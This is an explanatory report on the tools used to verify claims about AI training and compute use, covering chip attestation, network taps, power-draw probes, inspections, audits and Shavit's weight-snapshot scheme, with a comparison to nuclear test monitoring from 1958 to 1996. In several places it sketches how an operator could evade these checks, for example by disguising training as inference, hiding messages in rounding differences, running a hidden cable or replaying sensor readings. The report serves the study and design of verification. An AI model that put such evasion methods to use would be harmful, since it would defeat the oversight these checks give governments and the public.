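# Who builds AI verification tools, and how their incentives shape the tools

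## What AI verification is and what it takes to build it

AI verification means producing evidence that lets an outsider check a claim about how someone builds, runs or secures an AI system, without having to trust whoever makes the claim. For example, a developer may claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, or a government may claim that nobody on its territory is training a model above an agreed size. Donor-funded nonprofits, universities, government agencies, AI developers, chipmakers and start-ups all build tools for checking such claims. Some tools sit inside a chip, some clamp onto a power cable, and some are in-person inspections. These differences may come from the technical problem or from the circumstances of the people working on it.

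Much of the thinking about AI verification comes from arms control. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which the states in an agreement can assess each other's compliance. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of deals either side could accept. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, has a wider list of things to check without exposing the developer's secrets: training runs, safety tests, test results and computing capacity.

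The prover is the party making a claim, and the verifier is the party checking it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview led by the research organisation RAND, takes both terms from computer security. A company or a state can be the prover, and a government office or a neutral third party can be the verifier. A workload is a job running on AI chips. Training is the workload that makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over many steps. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

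### One claim, checked five ways

An operator might declare that the chips in its data centre are used only for inference, which means serving a finished model to users, and not for training. Somebody may need to check this. Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that one proposed international agreement would restrict or prohibit training above certain sizes but allow inference, and that the same chips can do both.

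The claim has an easy half and a hard half. The operator can show that its model produced a particular answer. To show that nothing else ran, it has to account for all the time on all the chips. (It might also own a second data centre that it never declared, which is a separate problem and one that the five checks below mostly leave alone.)

The verifier could start with attestation, a statement signed with a chip's built-in secret key that identifies the chip or the software on it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how Nvidia's H100 does this. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip at the factory. A verifier's program later collects a chain of five certificates, in which each certificate authenticates the next, from Nvidia's root certificate down to the chip's. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them is no longer valid. The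 program then collects a signed report with 64 records, which hold hashes (short digital fingerprints) of components such as the firmware, and compares them with approved hashes from another Nvidia service.

All this identifies the chip, its firmware and its driver, but not whether the job on the chip is training. To learn that, the verifier needs confidential computing, which is hardware that keeps data sealed during processing and can attest to the code that handles it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the main processor signs a measurement of the software present at launch and the AI chip adds its own report. The verifier must still know that this software cannot train and that the operator did not temporarily switch the feature off. Baker and colleagues outline "workload certificates", in which chips would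 sign a record of the code and data behind every result. A limited version exists, but making the record complete, so that an operator cannot leave out a job, is much harder.

Whoever builds this check needs the chipmaker's keys, or at least its consent. In documentation for the separate security chips on some of its equipment, Nvidia (2025) states that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the power of approval to a chosen verifier. Some outsiders have tried to avoid depending on the chipmaker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences between chips in place of the burned-in key. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) gives a chip calculations to run and uses its speed to infer how busy it is.

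A second kind of check monitors the data centre's cables instead of its chips. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable for checking, and recomputation reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would combine the two. In this design, taps on every link between the chips and the outside world compute a hash of everything that passes. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where machines rerun the work.

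Sampling reduces the verifier's work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of traffic volume.

Taps at the boundary are meant to keep the operator from getting the result of secret training out of the building, but they do not stop the training itself. To show that no large training run took place, Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adding up the work that the verifier has confirmed and comparing it with what the chips could have done. This comparison is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job that an operator honestly declares at 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5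 × 10^25. Checking work by rerunning it is also difficult, because AI chips round their numbers slightly differently from run to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains how a cheating operator can blame a mismatch on rounding, or hide messages in it.

Building a tap does not require a chipmaker's key. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The builder needs entry to the data centre, access to the operator's stored records, and a facility for the reruns that both sides accept as secure. The design also depends on someone physically watching the site, which the engineers leave to others, because one hidden cable would defeat it.

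The third check measures electrical current. A chip updates the model's weights after each training step but never during inference, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update leaves a recognisable trace in the current the chip draws. A probe around the power cable can detect the trace without relying on the operator's software. Experiments in 2026 detected hidden training this way on single chips, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to the power draw of a whole data centre.

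The probe again needs no key, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access to the hardware and probably a regulator's continuous presence on site. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, adds that if a detector learns only from permitted work, the verifier has to record honest inference on the operator's own chips and make sure the operator does not train during the recording. Otherwise the detector learns to treat training as normal. Even a good detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so someone also needs the right to investigate what it did.

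An operator with something to hide will also try to make training look like inference. All of these checks therefore need red-teaming, in which skilled attackers try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Good attackers are scarce, and hardware-security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research labs to stress-test their products. For checks between rival states, Baker and colleagues suggest red-teaming by intelligence agencies or through an international contest under NIST, the US standards agency. Cankaya warns in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that people easily underestimate what great powers can do to defeat such checks.

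Fourth, the verifier could send an inspector to count chips, check seals and cameras, look for the hidden cable and interview staff. The inspector can't tell what a rack of servers is computing by watching it, so in this example the inspector mostly makes the other checks trustworthy.

Above all, an inspector needs a mandate, meaning a legal duty or official assignment to do a task or to make others do it. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and discussed how feasible three of them would be for AI. Krawec rated the feasibility of a public database of open sources as high, since it needs nobody's consent, and that of voluntary reports by developers as medium, since they last only as long as the companies agree. Krawec rated an itemised inventory of the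 hardware in each data centre as low because no central body has the power to demand it. These are one author's judgements, but they suggest why a mandate matters, since the inventory itself would not be hard to draw up.

The last check is an audit of the company's logs of which jobs ran, for whom, and on how many chips. It needs the least equipment but gives the weakest evidence, because the company keeps the records itself. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that even a chip's own power and temperature readings pass through software that the operator controls, which could invent readings or replay old ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts audits as one route but notes in its brief that they require some access and trust, and that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Forging logs is harder where employees can safely report it. To see the records, the auditor needs either the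 developer's permission or a law that overrides a refusal. If the developer also pays the auditor, the auditor's independence is in doubt.

### Money, mandate, access and secrecy

The requirements in the example fall under four constraints. Money matters least for the tap and the probe and most for work inside the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts on hardware-based verification between states. The most optimistic estimate was tens of millions of dollars and two years, while the most pessimistic view was that it is totally impossible. Baker and colleagues calculate that if existing chips turned out to be too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A mandate determines whether the operator is required to let verifiers in or merely allowed to. Different parties control different kinds of access. The chipmaker holds the keys, the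 operator controls the building, and the developer holds the records.

Secrecy affects all of these. The operator wants to protect its model and its users' data. The verifier may want to hide its tests so that nobody prepares for them. A state worries that a rival's measuring device could also be used for spying, and Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty of some agreements. Secrecy also changes the tools. The design by Cankaya and colleagues sends the verifier hashes instead of the traffic, which no operator would hand over. In a pilot that Baker and colleagues describe, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used confidential computing to run safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Publishing a method lets more people find its faults, including people who want to exploit them.

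The table gives typical positions. Individual organisations depart from them: Google, for instance, both develops models and designs chips.

| Builder | Money | Mandate | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | Have donors' grants; need no customer | Lack any power to compel | Lack keys, sites and records of their own | Can publish freely; few can hold state or company secrets |
| Universities | Have research grants and skilled staff; lack industrial budgets | Lack any power to compel | Can attack hardware that they buy or rent; lack its internal designs | Expect to publish, which fits badly with secrets |
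| Government agencies | Have public budgets, which politics can cut | Can have legal powers at home; need a treaty abroad | Can negotiate or compel entry; some have expert attackers; most lack chip designs | Can hold secrets; often cannot share what they find |
| AI developers | Have large budgets with many rival uses | Lack authority over competitors | Have their own records, models and staff; usually lack chip keys | Guard their models; outsiders cannot rely on their word |
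| Chipmakers | Have large revenues | Have no duty to verify unless a law creates one | Have the keys and designs; lack their customers' records | Guard their designs, so outsiders struggle to check them |
| Start-ups | Have investors or customers, who expect a return | Lack any power to compel | Have what customers grant | Must keep customers' secrets |

No row in the table has everything needed to build a verification tool. Even Kimpson's test on a single chip drew on a university, the research training programme MATS, and Amodo Design, which supplied the chip and the sensing equipment.

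### Which way the causation runs

The table fits two explanations that are about equally natural. One is that a builder's resources and incentives shape its tools. Nonprofits have no keys, so they design instruments that need none, while chipmakers have keys and customers, so they build attestation that customers will pay for. The other is that a tool's requirements determine who should build it. Some tools have to be inside the chip, so only a chipmaker can finish them. Others have to work even if the chipmaker takes part in the cheating, so a chipmaker is the wrong organization to build them, whatever its budget.

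Cankaya and colleagues give a reason of the second kind. They avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust because, they argue, no single technique can assure a state that a capable rival has not tampered with a chip. That argument would apply equally to a team at Nvidia. But this team came from research programmes, a university and small organisations, and could hardly have added a function to Nvidia's chips even if it had wanted to. Their design could therefore reflect either their argument or their lack of access to the chips, and the reasons people publish for a design are weak evidence of why they chose it.

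Better evidence comes from cases where different kinds of organisation try to build the same tool. If their designs are similar, the task probably determined the design, but if the designs vary with each builder's resources, the institution mattered more. Confidential computing on AI chips is one such case, and the evidence from it is mixed. As Gu and colleagues recount, outside researchers proposed a system named Graviton in 2018 that required changes to the chip's command processor. Nvidia's hardware was closed to them, so they could only evaluate the system by emulation. Others tried using software alone. Nvidia then built confidential computing into its Hopper chips and sold the first commercial version. Researchers working on some other types of AI chip generally had more freedom to customise the hardware, which suggests that the obstacle was lack of access to the design and had little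 to do with being a researcher.

Nvidia seems to have built this tool because it had the necessary access, but the product also reflects its business of selling to cloud customers. The tool's certificates lead back to Nvidia, and so much of it is closed that Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct it partly by intercepting messages between the software and the chip. Its security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the wiring. That exclusion is acceptable for a bank renting chips, but probably not for a state checking on a rival. Nvidia may have left these attacks out because its customers don't need that protection, but they are also hard for anyone to stop, so the exclusion could simply reflect what is feasible to engineer.

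The other useful comparison is of one body before and after its funding or mandate changed. If an agency gains the right to enter data centres and the same staff then switch from remote sensing to inspections, the mandate shaped the tool. If they carry on as before, it probably did not. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the change, since a funder may choose a group because it already planned the work, and people carry ideas between employers. Gabriel Kulp was at RAND when he co-wrote the 2025 overview, which already proposed sensors for power draw, and he published the current measurements from Intelligence Security Laboratories a year later. The idea predates his move, which is slight evidence that the new employer was not its source, but this is a single case.

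The tools that nobody attempted are the hardest to interpret. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, most of the technical problems on their list had received little or no work. Their explanation is that security researchers can normally trust somebody, whether the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud provider, but here all of them might collude with the user on a government's orders. Few customers need protection from such collusion. The problems may also be very hard, and we can't tell which explanation is right until somebody with enough money and access makes a serious attempt.

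## Who built the monitoring of nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

People who build AI verification tools often take the monitoring of nuclear tests as their model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests learning from Project Vela (the Pentagon's research programme on detecting tests) and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions. The history of test monitoring is a fair test of whether a builder's position shapes the tool, because weapons laboratories, universities, a nonprofit and several governments all worked on the problem over nearly forty years, and later explosions settled some of their arguments.

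### One explosion to go on

In the 1950s, fear of radioactive fallout led to calls for a ban on nuclear tests, and the US and the Soviet Union began to discuss one. Explosions in the air or the sea produce sound, radio waves or debris that instruments can detect easily. A deeply buried explosion produces only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also send through the Earth. In July 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to determine whether a network of instruments could detect secret underground tests. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996).

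Yevgeni Federov, who led the Soviet delegation, wanted 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Richard Latter of RAND and Harold Brown of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of tremors as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, which he expected to identify 90% of tremors as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a version of Penney's plan but left open who could order an inspection of a suspicious tremor. The Western side wanted every unexplained event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted a veto over inspections.

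The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that Soviet and American scientists in these talks disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theories and the handling of data. The Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy, and its scientists were optimistic about monitoring tests without them. The American government feared secret tests in a closed society, and its scientists asked for more stations. But the scientists had only one explosion to extrapolate from, so an honest scientist could have reached almost any position between the two.

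### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, is a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground should first move down at some stations. Western experts objected that anyone could reverse the reading at most stations by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion. The method also turned out to be poor because background noise often hides the first movement.

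New American tests in October 1958 made the prospects look worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Part of Romney's estimate was a formula linking seismic magnitude *m* to explosive yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

This formula equated a magnitude of 4.75, the threshold the US proposed for a ban in 1960, with a yield of about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the yield at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock weakens seismic waves less. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost no earthquakes in the two countries could be mistaken for nuclear tests.

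A country could also try to muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes it and sends out strong seismic waves. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that in a large enough cavity the rock would only flex and spring back, which could weaken the signal by a factor of as much as 300. An American government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle, though with a factor below 300. Digging such a cavity was expensive. One American project budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to test a 100-ton explosion, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

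The people who pressed the evasion argument hardest often had a stake in testing. A complete ban would have ended much of the weapons laboratories' work. Edward Teller of Livermore compared the monitors to police chasing a bootlegger who had the advantage. In 1963 Livermore's director, John Foster, opposed even a treaty that left underground testing legal. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, supported the treaty on condition that a vigorous underground programme continued. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, had earlier announced that instruments detected the Rainier test no further than 250 miles away. It raised the figure to about 2,300 miles after scientists protested.

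Even Hans Bethe, one of the most prominent supporters of a ban, presented the muffling theory to the Soviet delegation alongside Latter. Supporters and opponents of the ban both accepted the physics, but they disagreed about how likely anyone was to build such a cavity in secret. Their interests may well have swayed that judgment.

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground. American military chiefs supported it in return for commitments that included continued underground testing and better monitoring. As a result, the weapons laboratories kept their work, and seismologists got more work on detecting tests.

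### What Vela paid for

In March 1959 the Berkner panel recommended that the US spend about $18 million a year on improving seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. National support for pure seismology until then had been about $0.7 million a year. The Pentagon began Vela that September through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Bates's *Vela Uniform*, an abstract from January 1961, put spending on the seismic part of the programme at $10 million in the first year and then at a rate of about $66 million a year. The National Research Council counts $202 million for seismology before 1970, so either spending slowed or the two figures cover different things.

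Before Vela, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, seismology depended on a handful of dedicated people with few resources, and most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 120 stations with identical equipment. According to *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020), a historian's account, 75 stations had received instruments by 1964, but the Eastern Bloc, China and France stayed out. Vela also paid for satellites, seismometers in deep boreholes, and arrays, which combine the signals of many seismometers to suppress noise. About $6 million a year of ARPA's money went to universities until 1983.

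This spending soon helped solve the identification problem. Seismologists, many of them at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, compared P-waves with surface waves, which are relatively weak in explosions. James Brune and colleagues reported in 1963 that most earthquakes in their sample produced surface waves five to ten times larger than those of explosions with similar short-period waves. In a later analysis of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, 90% could be ruled out as explosions because they were too deep or too far out to sea, and comparing the two types of waves identified the rest.

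Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the US wanted in 1963. Richards worked at Lamont, so this is partly a judgement on colleagues' work. But the Pentagon funded Richards for over three decades, and the conclusion reflects badly on several Pentagon witnesses.

The instruments' design seems to have followed from the task. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that the network's engineers adjusted the seismometers' response to catch surface waves from very small events. Anyone trying to separate explosions from earthquakes would have wanted the same. Access to Soviet territory made more difference. Because nobody expected to put stations inside the Soviet Union, American researchers concentrated on waves that they could record more than 2,000 kilometres away. They paid less attention to the stronger waves at short range,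 and returned to them when stations inside the country became a real prospect.

### Two ways to weigh an explosion

In 1974 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors now had to measure an explosion's size as well as detect it. The hot rock under Nevada weakens P-waves more than the rock under Kazakhstan does, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates the size of Soviet tests. The US had seen the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

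*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Air Force's monitoring centre corrected for this. The centre's scientific panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. This is understandable for a body whose worst failure would be to miss a violation. But it also meant that tests near the limit could look illegal, and through most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

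Officials told Congress that seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent kinds of seismic wave would have helped. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = exp(ln *K* / √*Z*)

With *K* = 2, two methods give 1.6 and three give 1.5. Measuring a few Soviet explosions of known size would have reduced the remaining error.

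The Reagan administration instead promoted CORRTEX, a method that the weapons laboratories favoured. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes it. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But the method needs advance notice and a hole beside the bomb, so it can't detect a secret test. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as good. That year Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear policy, wrote that some officials welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would delay a complete ban.

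Gaffney's account is the best evidence in this history that an institution's aims affected which tool it backed. Van der Vink and Paine go further and blame a conflict of interest, since the bodies that judged whether a ban was verifiable opposed one. Both writers had interests too, as Paine worked for the nonprofit behind the 1986 seismic stations and van der Vink for IRIS, a university consortium that ran its own stations. The other side also had a technical case. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic measurements were too inaccurate to verify the limit. When Soviet scientists published the yields of past tests in 1989, outsiders could compare four of them with recordings from Norway. All four seismic estimates were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields, which supports the seismologists, though four tests is a small sample.

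### A nonprofit puts seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the US to do the same. Reagan's officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small tests in Kazakhstan, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), a memoir by the physicist Frank von Hippel. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental nonprofit, had already realised that seismometers around the Nevada test site could detect secret American tests without anyone entering the site. Cochran recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he thought nobody would fund a project that monitored only the US, until a colleague suggested monitoring both countries.

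NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to put three stations around each country's main test site. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987), Cochran told an audience of physicists that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. He now remembers three foundations giving half a million dollars each. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments, and the Soviet side built the permanent sites. The first station opened on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. The Soviet leadership's decision to support the project, *On building seismic stations* (1986), is dated the same day.

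The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes and American tests in Nevada, but at first they could not record Soviet tests. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, an officer flew in before each test to seal the instruments, and in the first months the stations were down about half the time. The visits gave NRDC advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet government had never given to any outsider. In September 1987 Soviet teams set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons near the test site to imitate a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavity. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reported that Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, had concluded that stations well over 1,000 kilometres away could detect such a test. Archambeau advocated a ban, but the recordings also confirmed that P-waves lose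 less strength under Kazakhstan than under Nevada, a difference the Air Force's correction had understated.

The American half went less well because the Reagan administration refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the sites around Nevada unless they first watched a CORRTEX demonstration. The seismologists did not get there for more than a year.

NRDC's position shows in the project's speed, location and publicity, but much less in its equipment. The stations followed the specifications of a global research network that seismologists were already planning, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. One of the San Diego seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he wanted to distance himself from any politics NRDC might have.

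The stations' effect on Washington is harder to establish. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, and NRDC credited its project with winning over moderates. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine, then a congressional aide who worked on the bill, stresses the bill's reciprocal design. The cut-off was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal for 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, while still complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. But from 1988 IRIS and the US Geological Survey set up a larger network with the Soviet Academy, and the Air Force later took over funding the Scripps team. NRDC had shown that the Soviet government would allow such stations, and government bodies with steadier funding then ran them.

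### The governments' own experiments

Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories began designing the Joint Verification Experiment in Geneva in 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both sides measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September, each using its own cable method. Only governments could have arranged this, because it required letting foreign experts work next to a bomb.

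CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's stated error, so it proved neither a violation nor a failure of the method. The US government then refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, although the Soviet side had apparently agreed to publication, so outsiders could not use the yield to check their formulas.

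The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with the ratification of the 150-kiloton treaty in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine saw the argument over that limit as a detour from a complete ban. Both views could be right. The negotiators of the complete ban, which was finished in 1996, returned to seismology and planned a network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, supported by sensors for radioactivity and for sound in air and water. The network's data centre grew out of a prototype that ARPA had funded. Seismology had improved by then, but the US government's new willingness to stop testing was probably the larger change.

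Between about 1988 and 1990, Britain's Ministry of Defence ran six practice inspections at government sites to prepare for the chemical weapons treaty, not a nuclear one. A minister told Parliament that the aim was to learn whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting secrets at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). The government presented a 25-page analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), to the negotiators in Geneva. A nonprofit could not have run these inspections, because whoever ran them had to own the secrets and be able to grant access to the sites. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo, blogging as tomsmilton, calls for similar trials in British data centres and admits to "talking our own book".

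### Where the analogy fails

States owned the bombs, the test sites and most of the expertise. Once the US and Soviet governments agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment, they could order their own laboratories to run it. Companies own most AI chips and models, so a government that signed an AI agreement would still have to compel or persuade them to open their data centres. Unlike the operators of a Soviet test site, these companies also have secrets to keep from one another.

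Seismic waves cross borders without the prover's consent. American monitors detected a Soviet test in February 1962 and announced it the same day, and seismic arrays in Norway covered the Soviet test site in the Arctic. Much of Vela's money went into better ways to detect tests from outside the country. No known signal from an AI workload travels this way, and the power-cable probe and the network tap need access to the operator's site. The stations in Kazakhstan, the joint experiment and the British rehearsals also needed the host's permission, so they are the closer precedents for AI. All of them came nearly three decades after the Geneva conference, and the two on Soviet soil were not possible until Gorbachev was in power.

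AI researchers can get test data more easily than nuclear test monitors could, because anyone can rent a chip, try to disguise a training run on it, and study the result. The experts of 1958 had a single explosion to learn from, and for decades Western seismologists had no Soviet tests of known size to calibrate against.

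## First proposals from company and university researchers, 2020 to 2023

AI verification began at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from companies, universities and civil society groups discussed how AI developers could earn trust. This was a less formal start than that of nuclear test monitoring, for which governments sent the first experts to Geneva. The workshop led to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in 2020. The engineering firm Amodo dates the start of the field to this report.

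By first-listed employer, 31 of the 59 authors worked at universities or academic institutes, 18 at companies and 10 at think tanks or other nonprofits. OpenAI employed 10 of them, Google five and Intel one. None worked at Nvidia or a government agency, so the group had no control over the main AI chips and no power to make anyone use its ideas.

### Why a developer would want checks

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether an organisation followed its own. Brundage and colleagues gave developers two main reasons to want their claims to be checkable. The first was trust. They argued that passengers board a plane because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity. The second was competition. A developer that spends time on safety may lose ground to one that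 cuts corners, and would feel less pressure to rush if it could check that its rivals were being careful too.

They also listed reasons for a developer to refuse. It has commercial secrets and personal data to protect, and some of what it knows could help people misuse its systems. If it reports its own failures, others can learn from them, but only that developer is embarrassed.

The report makes ten recommendations in three groups. The institutional ones concern people's incentives. Outside auditors would get secure access to private information, developers would red-team their systems and pay bounties to outsiders who found bias or safety problems, and companies would share incident reports. Brundage and colleagues left open who should pay for the audits. One option they raised was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to provide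 the oversight.

The software group covers audit trails (records of how people built and used a system), research into how models reach their outputs, and ways of training models without exposing personal data. Federated learning, for instance, trains a shared model on many people's devices and leaves the raw data there.

The hardware group comes closest to later verification work. It begins with secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a chip that protect the data and code inside them. Ordinary processors had them, but specialised AI chips did not. In one trial on an ordinary processor, an enclave slowed the training of a small image model by about 5%. The larger obstacle was that AI chip makers might have to pay for a new security design with every generation of chip. The group also includes precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. An auditor could then compare a company's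 declared projects with its total computing power, as Scher and Thiergart later proposed for treaties.

The last recommendation was that governments give academics more money for computing. Outsiders can't test claims about very large models without that money, but one would also expect a group with so many academics to ask for it. The authors acknowledged that they had favoured mechanisms within their own expertise.

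### What became of the recommendations

OpenAI wrote in *Improving verifiability*, its announcement of the report, that it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms". The follow-up is easiest to trace for four of the ten mechanisms.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that employed three of the report's authors, had already begun a database of AI incidents when the report came out. Nvidia later built confidential computing into its AI chips, as the report's authors had hoped a chipmaker would, but it had cloud customers to sell the feature to. OpenMined, one of the open-source privacy projects that the report recommended developers support, later took part in the British government's pilot with Anthropic. Any of these could have happened without the report. The link to the report is clearer for auditing. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, later co-founded a nonprofit to promote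 auditing, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he traces the idea to the 2020 report.

Most of the recommendations are steps for developers to take voluntarily. None involves a government making anything compulsory, although the conclusion states that regulation will be necessary.

### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral student at Harvard, took up a narrower problem three years later. Suppose that governments agree on a rule for large training runs, such as a limit on their size or a ban on certain data. How could a verifier tell that nobody had secretly broken it? Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out an answer. (Chinchilla was a language model of the time.)

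A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds a slice of the weights during training. In the scheme's first step, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy this slice to storage that the owner controls. The firmware would also compute a hash of the slice and store the hash where the owner can't alter it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

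The owner, who is the prover here, also keeps a record of every training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that accounts for it. A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so an unrelated training run would almost never produce the same slice.

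An owner could still invent a transcript, so the verifier reruns parts of it. Starting from one checkpoint, *W*<sub>i</sub>, the verifier trains the model on the next *k* batches of data and compares the result, *W*′<sub>i+k</sub>, with the checkpoint that the owner reported. The segment passes if the distance between them is below a small tolerance:

‖*W*<sub>i+k</sub> − *W*′<sub>i+k</sub>‖ < ε

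The tolerance allows for differences in rounding. Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier checks only some segments. Shavit borrowed the method from "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model.

To protect the owner's secrets, the reruns would take place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The owner would supply the files, and the cluster would check them against hashes submitted earlier. The verifier would learn only whether the transcript passed and whether the run obeyed the rule.

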